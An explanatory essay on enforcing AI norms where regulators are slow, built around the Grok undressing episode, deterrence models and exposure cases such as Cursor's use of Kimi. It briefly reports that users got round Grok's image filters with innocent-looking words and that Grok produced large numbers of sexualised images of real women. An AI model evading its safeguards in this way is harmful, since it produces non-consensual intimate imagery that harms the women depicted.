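# Enforcing AI norms where central authorities are absent or slow to respond

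## What counts as an AI norm, and why do regulators often arrive too late?

An AI norm is a shared rule about how people should build, release or use artificial intelligence. Some AI norms are also law in some countries, while others rest only on what programmers, artists or website owners expect of one another. People who break an AI norm may never go to court, but they may well face informal sanctions, which are penalties that others impose without legal authority, such as criticism, exclusion, blocking or refusal to deal with them.

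Informal sanctions matter most in the parts of the AI world that have no single owner. A trained AI model is largely a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Some developers keep that file on their own computers and sell access to it online. Others release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Someone who modifies the weights, for example by training the model further on a few hundred photographs of one actress, produces a derivative model. They can then upload it to a model host, a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai that stores and distributes other people's models. Pictures from the model may circulate on the fediverse, a collection of independently run social media servers that exchange posts through a common protocol. Each server's operators can stop exchanging posts with a server they object to. Any service built around the model will also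 need intermediaries, the payment processors, app stores, web hosts and domain registrars it depends on to take money and stay online. All of these parties can penalize a rule-breaker, who usually responds by exit, which means moving to another host, server, name or country.

Four AI norms recur in these disputes. The first, which has the most law behind it, is that nobody should make or share sexual images of a real person without that person's consent. Such images, including those made with AI, are usually called non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII. According to Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, sharing them was already a crime in the UK when creating them became one on 6 February 2026. The second norm is that whoever publishes a derivative model should name the base model it came from. Third, website owners expect AI companies to respect a site's wish not to be scraped,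 or copied in bulk by an automated program. Owners usually refuse scraping in a small text file called robots.txt. The fourth norm is that nobody should distribute models built for attacks, such as one tuned to write malware or phishing emails.

Nobody can punish a breach they do not know about, and outsiders can detect some breaches far more easily than others. When someone alters a woman's picture to undress her and posts it under her own photograph, everyone can see it. Proving that a developer failed to credit another model may require comparing two sets of weights, and people may share a model built for attacks in a private chat.

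### Three enforcement gaps

Even when a law backs the norm, that law can fail for different reasons, and the reason determines what an informal sanction would have to achieve in its place.

Sometimes no regulator has jurisdiction. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's women members. They argue that most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. A regulator can also lack jurisdiction at home when a statute does not cover the act. In February 2026 Ofcom announced that it could not investigate the making of illegal images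 by the standalone version of xAI's chatbot Grok, because the UK's Online Safety Act does not generally cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one user in private.

Being based abroad does little by itself to protect a company from regulators. In *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada claimed authority over two American companies because they had users, subscribers and revenue in Canada. A Dutch court also asserted jurisdiction over the same companies, but declined to rule against the American parent of the social network X over images of fictitious people outside the Netherlands (Jahangir, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, 2026). The jurisdiction gap is therefore fairly narrow for a company with a name and customers to lose, but much wider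 for an anonymous site.

In other cases an authority has jurisdiction, but nobody is in a position to stop the use. A person who has downloaded an open-weight image model can run it on a private computer, offline and without an account. The developer has no log of what that person makes and cannot switch the model off. A model host can delete its copy to prevent new downloads from that host, but existing copies will still work. ITIF's *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* (2026), a think tank's list of proposals, starts from the premise that the technical ability to undress people in photographs "cannot be uninvented". It proposes that payment processors, advertisers, hosting providers and cloud companies refuse to support undressing services. That could hurt a business, but it would not stop someone who runs a model on their own computer and has no customers.

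The remaining gap is speed. An authority exists and a company could stop the harm by changing its software, but the harm runs its course before any legal decision. Much of the delay is deliberate. When Ofcom (2026) opened its case against X, it explained that the law requires it to gather and analyse evidence, issue a provisional decision, and hear the company's full reply before deciding. Collecting the evidence alone can take weeks. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of regulation, records that Ofcom scheduled an audit of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices that its own researchers managed. Such investigations typically take months, and Ofcom defends the pace by arguing that a fair process produces decisions that stand. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists possible penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue,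 whichever is greater, and court orders that would make payment providers or advertisers withdraw.

Countries also run these procedures separately. Online safety regulators have an international network, but Tech Policy Press' *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X Just Not Together* describes it as a coordination forum with no enforcement powers, whose members face national limits on what they may share with each other.

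### The Grok undressing episode

The Grok deepfake controversy that began in December 2025 is a good test of the speed gap because most of the usual reasons for slow enforcement were absent. Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter (2026), in *X's Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement*, called it a global stress test of online safety laws. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, pointed out that sexual images of children are the most clearly illegal kind of content. The companies responsible were easy to find and could change the product at any time.

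People could use Grok inside X, through a separate app and website, or by addressing its public account, @Grok, in a thread. The public account did the most damage. A stranger could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to show her in a bikini, and the image would appear in the same thread. xAI's acceptable-use policy already banned depicting people "in a pornographic manner". According to the companies, users got past the filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that xAI had considered the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk and had not considered that many users might try it at once.

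Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from a firm that collects posts on X to count Grok images. They found 311,762 in the nine days before 31 December, or about 35,000 a day, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, or about 490,000 a day. They ran two AI classifiers over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women, or roughly 200,000 a day.

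The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) took a random sample of 20,000 images from the eleven days to 8 January and classed 65% as sexualised. Scaled up, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, or 273,000 a day. The sample included 101 sexualised images of apparent children, extrapolated to about 23,000; with so few cases, sampling error alone is around a fifth in either direction. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a lower figure from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 an hour over 24 hours, or 160,000 a day.

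These estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The *New York Times* journalists' figure covers only women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children and treated swimwear as sexualised. The Center's researchers did not see the prompts or the original photographs, so they could not tell how many of their three million images were NCII. A fair reading of both estimates is 160,000 to 270,000 sexualised images a day, but the non-consensual share has not been measured.

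The table sets that rate of production against what the companies and the authorities did.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 Dec 2025 | xAI adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other users' pictures | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
| 28 Dec | X starts its crisis protocol | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
| 31 Dec | Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini; output averages about 490,000 images a day until 8 January | Conger and colleagues |
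| 5 Jan 2026 | Ofcom contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January for an explanation | Ofcom |
| 8 Jan | xAI restricts sexualised edits by @Grok and limits the account's image tool to paying users | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
| 12 Jan | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X | Ofcom |
| 14 Jan | xAI extends its restrictions to Grok inside X and, by its own account, to the separate app and website | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
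| 15 Jan | Canada's privacy commissioner opens a case | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
| By 16 Jan | Malaysia and Indonesia have blocked Grok | Figueiredo and colleagues |
| 26 Jan | The European Commission opens a case | Ofcom |
| 26 Mar | An Amsterdam court orders Grok and X to stop, with daily penalties | Jahangir |
| 11 Jun | Canada's commissioner finds that both companies broke privacy law and leaves the matter unresolved | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
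| 14 Oct | Ofcom narrows its case to illegal content, with no provisional decision | Ofcom |
| 3 Dec | The European Commission's case still has no outcome | Vergnolle |

Ofcom opened its formal case four days after the end of the nine-day peak in output that the journalists measured. The Amsterdam order came 77 days after xAI's first restriction. Neither the British nor the European case had produced a final decision by early December, when an EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect.

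Regulators probably had some influence in those first days. Ofcom's letter reached X three days before the restriction of 8 January and set a deadline one day after it. Victims were also protesting publicly that week, and newspapers were publishing counts. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each of these contributed, but Ofcom can fine a company a tenth of its revenue, so its letter exerts a different kind of pressure from a critical newspaper article. Malaysia and Indonesia also moved much faster than the investigators, by cutting off the service first. Ofcom could ask a court to have X blocked in the UK, but only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, and it said it would seldom do so because of the effect on free expression. Regulators are therefore slower partly because governments have chosen to put due process ahead of speed.

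The company's restrictions did make sexualised images less common. AI Forensics, a nonprofit whose figures the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites, found people in minimal attire in over half of the Grok images it analysed from 25 December to 1 January, and in close to 10% by 13–14 January. X claimed only that "unwanted sexual content violations" had fallen by about half, and the commissioner objected that X had not specified the baseline. Accounts differ on whether the restrictions also covered the separate app. xAI told the commissioner that they had done so since 14 January, but Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. On 9 March, Offlimits, a Dutch centre on online sexual abuse, used Grok to make a sexualised video of a real person from a single photograph. Jahangir reported that the companies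 wrote to Offlimits the same day to deny that Grok could still produce such material.

That video helped win the Amsterdam case. Offlimits and a victim support fund had sued because Offlimits thought regulators were too slow to keep up with the harm. The court set a penalty of €100,000 a day for each defendant, and the European Audiovisual Observatory reports a cap of €10 million for Grok. The Canadian finding had less force. The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that their safeguards worked, and they declined. In its news release, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called for privacy laws that include fines and the power to issue orders. New cases were still arriving in late November, when Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken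 by These Child Sex Allegations*.

### What it means for enforcement to work

X told the Canadian commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material after reports from users in Canada. The number is hard to interpret. It could be low because few such posts involved Canadians, few victims knew they could complain, or X rejected complaints. A larger number would be just as ambiguous, since removals rise both when a company becomes more diligent and when there is more to remove.

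For that reason, from here on an informal sanction "works" when less of the harm occurs, meaning that fewer people are digitally undressed, fewer sites are scraped against their owners' wishes, or fewer attacks use models built for the purpose. Shultz and colleagues likewise want regulation's success measured "by prevention, not takedowns". One reason is that, in their audit, search engines still listed pages from taken-down domains for 26 members of the European Parliament, so a politician's name could stay attached to a deepfake site after the site had gone.

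Any reduction also has to account for people who moved elsewhere. When X put @Grok's image tool behind a subscription, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate app still made pictures for people who paid nothing. Images made privately in the app may do less harm than those posted under the victim's own photograph, but a count of public posts on X would miss them, so a fall in that count cannot show how many people moved to the app.

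## When can a group keep its members to a rule without a court?

A group without a court can still refuse to deal with people who break its rules. Medieval merchants could stop trading with a cheat, and a model host can close the account of someone who uploads a model for undressing people in photos. Whether the threat changes anyone's behaviour depends on how much they would gain by breaking the rule and how much they would lose by being excluded. Economists write this comparison as a short inequality, which leaves out a great deal but explains why a ban that looks severe can have no effect.

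### The deterrence condition

Suppose a model-maker can make a one-time gain of g by breaking a host's rule, such as by selling a model the host prohibits. If the host finds out, it shuts the model-maker out from the next period onwards, and the model-maker loses L in customers, attention or help in each of those periods.

Most people care less about a loss next year than about a loss today. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much less. A loss one period away counts for δ times its size, a loss two periods away for δ² times its size, and so on. Permanent exclusion therefore weighs

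S = δL + δ²L + δ³L + …

The terms after the first equal the whole sum multiplied by δ, so S = δL + δS, which gives S = δL/(1 − δ).

Hosts miss many breaches. If p is the probability that the host both detects a breach and punishes it, the expected loss is p times S, and a self-interested person keeps to the rule when

g ≤ pδL/(1 − δ).

The threshold is the same for someone who would keep breaking the rule for as long as they got away with it, because a gamble that loses on average still loses on average when repeated.

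With g = 10, L = 2 and δ = 0.9, a banned member loses 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18, so the host must catch and punish at least 10/18 of breaches, or about 56%, to deter them. If a rival host opens that accepts the prohibited models and gives banned users half of what they lost, L falls to 1 and the loss from exclusion falls to 9. That is less than the gain of 10 from breaking the rule, so even a member who is certain to be caught comes out ahead. Hiring more moderators would not change this. The original host would have to make membership worth more or persuade the rival to honour its bans.

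Delay also weakens the threat. When δ is 0.9, each period of delay before a ban takes effect reduces its weight by a tenth. With L back at 2 and detection certain, a ban that starts five periods late still weighs 10.6, but a sixth period of delay reduces that to 9.6, and the ban no longer deters.

L measures how much the rule-breaker values what they lose, regardless of how much the victim suffers. A woman whose face ends up in a pornographic video may live with it for years, while the person who made the video loses an account they hardly used. For someone who runs an open-weight model offline and wants nothing from other users, L is close to zero. The condition also concerns only deterrence, so it doesn't help once someone has done irreversible harm.

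### How the others find out

In a small community, p can be close to 1. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied ranchers in Shasta County, California, who settled disputes about stray cattle by local custom and largely ignored the law. Neighbours expected the owner of a stray to fetch it and make up for the damage. They gossiped about owners who did not, and if gossip failed, they might threaten to harm the animal. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the norms between ranchers and landowners as a prominent example in *Sustaining Cooperation*, and point out that exclusion is a powerful threat in small groups, where members can observe one another accurately. The ranchers also expected to live side by side for decades and could not move their ranches to escape a bad reputation.

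Two people who share models online may never deal with each other again. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that a community can sustain cooperation even when partners keep changing and each person knows only their own experience. The method is contagion, in which everyone starts out honest and anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too. Cheating then spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the person who began it, so a patient person will not begin. But a single mistake can set off the same collapse. The economist Glenn Ellison found a version that survives random mistakes, but Sugaya and Wolitzky cite his warning that contagion would still fail if one "crazy" player always cheated, and any open online community should expect at least one such player.

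The alternative is to tell people more about the strangers they meet. Kandori also analysed communities in which everyone carries a visible label that changes with their conduct. A good label has to hold more than a list of past actions, because a merchant who refuses to trade with a cheat looks the same on a list of refusals as one who lets down an honest partner. Alexander Wolitzky's survey of this research, *Cooperation in Large Societies*, separates knowing what a partner did from knowing the context or the partner's standing.

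Somebody has to keep such records, and people have to consult them. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how a private judge could arrange both. The model draws on medieval merchant law and the Champagne fairs, which dominated European trade in the thirteenth century. In the model, no two traders meet twice. If nobody keeps records, everyone cheats, because nothing a trader does today can affect how the next partner treats them.

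The judge cannot make anyone pay. Before a deal, each trader pays a fee to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments. If one trader then cheats, the other can complain, at some further cost, and the judge orders the cheat to pay damages. The cheat may refuse, but the judge records the refusal, and from then on nobody will trade honestly with the cheat.

This works only if each step benefits the person who takes it. Traders pay the fee because the judge hears complaints only from people who asked beforehand, so anyone who skips the fee is an easy victim. Victims complain because the damages exceed the cost of complaining. Cheats pay the damages because their future trade is worth more. If an honest deal earns 1 and the fee is Q, the extra gain from cheating must not exceed (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ). This is the deterrence condition again, with p = 1 and L = 1 − Q. In one of the paper's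 examples, cheating earns seven times as much as an honest deal, and the fee takes a third of honest profits. At δ = 0.9, future trade is worth ⅔ × 9 = 6, exactly the extra gain from cheating.

Their condition also limits how burdensome complaining can be. If victims would lose more by complaining than they could hope to recover, they stay silent, the record stays empty and members gain by cheating. The same would happen if a website made the subject of a deepfake fill in long forms and prove her identity before a moderator would look at it.

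Milgrom and colleagues showed with a model that private records could support trade among strangers, but the Champagne fairs are poor evidence that they ever did so on their own. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined the evidence and found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts. By the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. The counts did use exclusion. After men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims received compensation. But this threat came from a ruler with courts and officials behind him.

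### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

A record is useful only if the people who consult it agree about what belongs in it. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) puts this agreement at the centre of its account of law without a state. Its model has one seller and two buyers, and nobody can force the seller to do anything. Suppose the seller charges 10 for goods that cost 5 to supply, and can sometimes save the 5 by delivering something worthless. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, losing one buyer for one period costs the seller 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is less than the 5 saved, so the seller gains by cheating. If both buyers boycott the seller, the loss doubles to 9 and the seller delivers properly.

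The other buyer, however, has lost nothing and may not see what was wrong, because each buyer judges deliveries by private standards that outsiders cannot work out. Hadfield and Weingast argue that the buyers therefore need a "common logic", a public system for classifying conduct as wrongful or not. Village elders or a merchants' guild could supply it, and they would not need the power to enforce their decisions.

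In the model, which has only two buyers, a buyer gives up a profitable purchase over someone else's complaint because joining the boycott shows everyone that the arrangement still works, and the buyer expects to need it one day. If either buyer fails to join, the other concludes that collective punishment is finished, and the seller is free to cheat both. This reasoning holds only if the classification of conduct is stable, applies to everybody and can cover new kinds of complaint. Otherwise, joining a boycott today would not protect the buyer later. Because the model needs both buyers to take part, it exaggerates how easily a boycott collapses. A large community can usually tolerate a few people ignoring a ban, though not many if one of them runs a popular alternative.

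AI communities often lack a common logic. The published counts of sexualised Grok images differed partly because the Center for Countering Digital Hate included swimwear. If professional researchers classify images differently, thousands of volunteer moderators on separate servers will too. Some disagreements are more basic. People who think a model's maker bears no responsibility for what users do with it will see no breach in uploading an undressing model, so they will not join a boycott over one.

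In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) count behaviour as normative when a widely shared convention of approval or disapproval encourages it. On their definition, a rule that nobody enforces is not a norm, even if everybody recites it. They add that sanctions can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good, so agreement alone does not make a community's rules worth enforcing.

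### Who will bear the cost of punishing?

Boycotts also hurt the people who carry them out. A host that bans its most popular uploader loses visitors, and a moderator who handles complaints gives up evenings. If everyone were purely selfish, they would all leave enforcement to others and nobody would do it, but laboratory experiments suggest that many people are not that selfish.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor got back only 0.4 and would have earned more by keeping the token. The students also played ten rounds with an extra step, in which they saw what each of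 the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. One punishment point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings from that round's project stage.

The table gives the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
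|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same four people throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the reshuffled groups, a punisher had only about a 13% chance of meeting a particular person again in the next round and would not have recognised them, so punishing promised little material benefit. Students still punished, and they punished more severely the less someone gave. In the fixed groups, students who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cost them about two thirds of their earnings. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2003), Fehr and Gächter concluded that negative emotions towards free riders drive this kind of punishment. That is more encouraging for AI norms whose breach makes people furious, such as the one against using AI to undress strangers in photos, than for norms such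 as giving credit on a model's page.

The experiment also lacked most of the obstacles that AI communities face. Every member saw every contribution, so no low contribution went undetected, and a contribution of 3 tokens out of 20 was hard to dispute. Students could not leave for another group, and those who were punished never learned who had punished them.

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let participants choose and move between two groups. Both groups shared contributions equally, but one also let members pay to penalise low contributors. Bownds (2006) quotes their result: participants disliked the group with penalties at first, but "the entire population migrates successively" to it and cooperates strongly. At first glance, this is good news for strict hosts that worry about losing users to lax ones.

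The comparison does not hold for every AI norm. Free riders in the experiment needed cooperators to exploit, so a group without penalties had nothing to offer them once the cooperators had left. Someone who wants to share undressing models needs only storage and an audience, and a site full of rule-breakers can supply both. When rule-followers leave, their departure therefore disciplines people who exploit their own group, such as developers who use others' work without credit, much better than it disciplines people who harm outsiders.

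Group members may also punish people who cooperate. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world and found that some punished high contributors as heavily as low ones. According to *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to profit from cooperation, while a substantial share of those in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to punish people more generous than themselves. *Human Nature the World Over* (Begley) describes this as revenge on the enforcers and reports that average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of what participants had. In some places, punishment of generous members cancelled the whole benefit of allowing punishment.

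Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. This correlation across countries does not show that better courts would make an online forum kinder, but it gives reason to doubt that informal sanctions will work best where law is absent. Forum members who like a lax rule may well punish the volunteer who reports violations. One remedy is to take decisions about punishment away from the group. In a later experimental paper that Fehr co-wrote, antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges decided whom to sanction.

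### Ostrom's principles and AI

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel-winning political scientist who studied shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems run by their users, some for centuries. She found that the lasting ones tended to have eight features in common. The limits of the group and of the shared resource are clear. The rules suit local conditions and require those who take from the resource to contribute to it. Most people affected by the rules can help change them. Monitors are users or answer to the users. Penalties match the seriousness and context of the offence. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Governments do not challenge the group's right to organise. In larger systems, small groups operate within bigger ones.

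Groups have two reasons to use graduated penalties, even though a harsher penalty always deters more in the deterrence condition. Groups make mistakes, and permanently banning an innocent member harms everyone. A permanent ban also ends the group's influence over the member, who has nothing further to lose. A warning followed by a short suspension leaves the member with most of L still to lose.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's eight principles to groups that share data, computing power, models, benchmarks or energy. It rates each combination of principle and resource on a four-point scale and finds graduated sanctions among the least developed areas, because exclusion is often the only penalty available. For example, a group of hospitals can train a joint model without pooling patient records, but if one sends in corrupted updates, the others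 can only expel that hospital. The ratings are Garrido-Merchán's own judgment, "a map, not a measurement", and do not show whether AI projects that follow more of the principles last longer or suffer fewer breaches.

AI models may also not resemble fisheries at all. A fish that one boat catches is gone for the others, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. Garrido-Merchán answers that the labor needed to host, document and maintain a model is limited. This is a good answer for disputes about free riding, in which companies profit from volunteers' work and give little back.

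Self-governance does not help much with misuse. Villagers who overfish ruin their own livelihood, so the people who make the rules also suffer when others break them. But the woman in a deepfake usually has no connection with the people who shared the model that produced it, and some of them may enjoy the result. A community that shares models for digitally undressing people could be durable, well run and satisfy all eight of Ostrom's principles. For such harms, outsiders need some way to penalize the group, either directly or through companies it depends on.

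### What enforcing an AI norm requires

To enforce an AI norm, a community needs someone to detect a breach, agreement that it was a breach, and people willing to punish it. The probability of punishment, p, is the product of the rates at which these three things happen. If a community notices 80% of breaches, agrees about 80% of those, and acts on 80% of the ones it agrees about, it punishes only 51% of all breaches, less than the 56% needed in the worked example.

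Exclusion must also take away something the rule-breaker cannot get from a rival, and the rule-breaker must not be able to return too soon under a new name. With the same numbers and certain detection, someone who returns that way after seven periods loses only 9.4 and still gains by breaking the rule. Keeping them out for eight periods raises the loss to 10.3, just enough to deter them. Many websites let people open a new account in minutes, and one person can open dozens.

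The four norms from the previous section differ not only in how easily outsiders can detect a breach, but also in whether people can identify the offender and are able and willing to punish them. Most people will agree that making a fake nude from a stranger's photograph is wrong, but an anonymous poster can easily return under another name. A developer who hides the origin of a derivative model usually wants credit under a lasting name and therefore has more to lose. Website owners may discover that a program is copying their pages but not who runs it. People who buy a model built for attacks know exactly what the seller has done, but don't want to punish the seller.

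## When does public exposure make an AI developer change course?

Public exposure is an obvious sanction to try on developers who hide where a derivative model came from, since they usually want credit for the model. Somebody finds evidence of a breach and publishes it, other people check the evidence, and the audience the developer depends on decides how to react. In the deterrence condition, exposure raises p, because once one person finds a breach, thousands can act on it. L is what the audience then withholds, such as subscriptions, investment or respect.

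### How Cursor came to name Kimi

Anysphere, a San Francisco company usually called Cursor after its AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 (Bloomberg, *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic*, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) advertised "frontier-level" coding at a low price and credited the improvement to the company's "first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large body of text, so a careful reader could infer that there was an earlier model, but Cursor did not say whose it was.

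Cursor's Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer called Fynn was experimenting with Cursor's connection settings when the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" appeared, less than three hours after the launch according to Wallstreetcn's *Cursor's self-developed new model surpasses Opus 4.6* (2026). *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026) reproduces Fynn's post on X, which described Composer 2 as "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" (reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward) and advised Cursor to "at least rename the model ID".

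Moonshot's staff soon had better evidence than a label, which could mislead on its own. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* (cozypet, 2026) reports that Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, examined Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a model reads, and found it identical to Kimi's. Du then publicly asked one of Cursor's founders why the company was not respecting the licence or paying fees. Two other Moonshot employees confirmed the connection but later deleted their posts.

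The licence lets anyone use Kimi K2.5 commercially, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its interface. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot had attached the same condition to its earlier K2 model in July 2025. Çelebi gives Cursor's reported revenue as at least $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is eight times the revenue threshold. Cursor's interface displayed only the name "Composer 2".

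On 20 March Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, wrote that Composer 2 "started from an open-source base", which accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model. Under further pressure he named Kimi, and said that Cursor complied with the licence through its terms with Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. Moonshot congratulated Cursor the same day from its official Kimi account. Its statement, which Willison (2026) quotes in full, described Cursor's use of Kimi through Fireworks as "part of an authorized commercial partnership". Aman Sanger, a Cursor founder, conceded that "it was a miss" to leave Kimi out of the launch post (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026).

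It is unclear whether Cursor breached the licence. A copyright holder can offer one customer different terms from those it offers the public, but Moonshot did not say in its statement whether it had waived the display requirement. Cursor did admit that it had failed to follow a separate AI norm, that developers should name the base model.

Cursor also began crediting Kimi in its publications. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which came out later that month, names Kimi K2.5 and explains that Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and other measures. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post about the report, Rush thanked the Kimi team. *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, Cursor's May announcement of its next model, included "Built on Kimi K2.5" among its headline points. Sanger had promised during the row to do better with future models, so exposure very probably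 caused the change. The correction was incomplete, though, because in April the original launch post still did not mention Kimi, although Cursor had added a link to the technical report.

Cursor had a lot to lose. Wallstreetcn reported that it was seeking investment at a $50 billion valuation, and that a rival, Windsurf, responded to the row by offering Kimi K2.5 free for a week. Cursor's customers were programmers who could understand the evidence, and VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* described posts by some who had already moved to a competing tool from Anthropic. It is unknown how many more left because of Kimi. Cursor did well enough for SpaceX to complete its purchase of the company in August, according to Faisal (2026) in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*.

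Critics were also asking for little. Cursor could satisfy them by adding a line to an announcement, and it kept using the model. So the episode is weak evidence that exposure could make a company give up something valuable.

Disclosing a Chinese base model can also draw criticism. In April two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, and they questioned three companies, including Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Faisal reports that Anysphere told them it would explore phasing such models out because of geopolitical risk. The programmers had objected to Cursor hiding a Chinese model, but the committees objected to American firms using one at all. A company that expects this objection has more reason to stay silent, and cozypet lists the awkwardness of relying on a Chinese model among the likely reasons for Cursor's omission.

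The discovery also depended on a slip, since Cursor could have renamed the identifier before launch. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that developers can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin, and licence terms are often lost in the process. Cases come to light when somebody is careless or an outsider is curious, and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

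### The mistakes that gave Llama3-V away

In an earlier case, the evidence was stronger and the developers backed down more fully. On 29 May 2024 two Stanford undergraduates, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, and a third author announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. They claimed it rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4V and cost under $500 to train. According to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub soon posted a long thread comparing it with MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

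TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that the Stanford students' model, Llama3-V, had very similar structure and code to ModelBest's MiniCPM model, with some variables renamed. It also used the same tokenizer, including special symbols that the MiniCPM team had invented. The students could still have borrowed published code and trained their own model. ModelBest then tested both models on Chinese characters from the Warring States period, more than two thousand years ago, using data that its researchers had spent months scanning and labelling and had never published. Llama3-V could also read the characters, and it made the same mistakes as ModelBest's model.

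Sharma and Garg apologised within a week of the launch and said they would withdraw the model. The director of Stanford's AI laboratory, Christopher Manning, condemned the copying, and nobody prominent defended it. Exposure removed the benefit of the breach as well as adding a penalty, because a copier can't win admiration for making a model once everyone knows who really made it. In the deterrence condition, g falls to almost nothing just as L takes effect. This doesn't happen when the breach produces something that stays useful after exposure.

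### When other people repeat the breach

On 26 November 2024 Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded a million posts from the social network Bluesky to Hugging Face's site for AI research. The posts came from Bluesky's public feed, and the dataset included details of who had written each one. Hundreds of people replied, many furious that nobody had asked them. Van Strien removed the dataset and apologised the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). In the apology, which 404 Media published, he accepted that he had violated "principles of transparency and consent".

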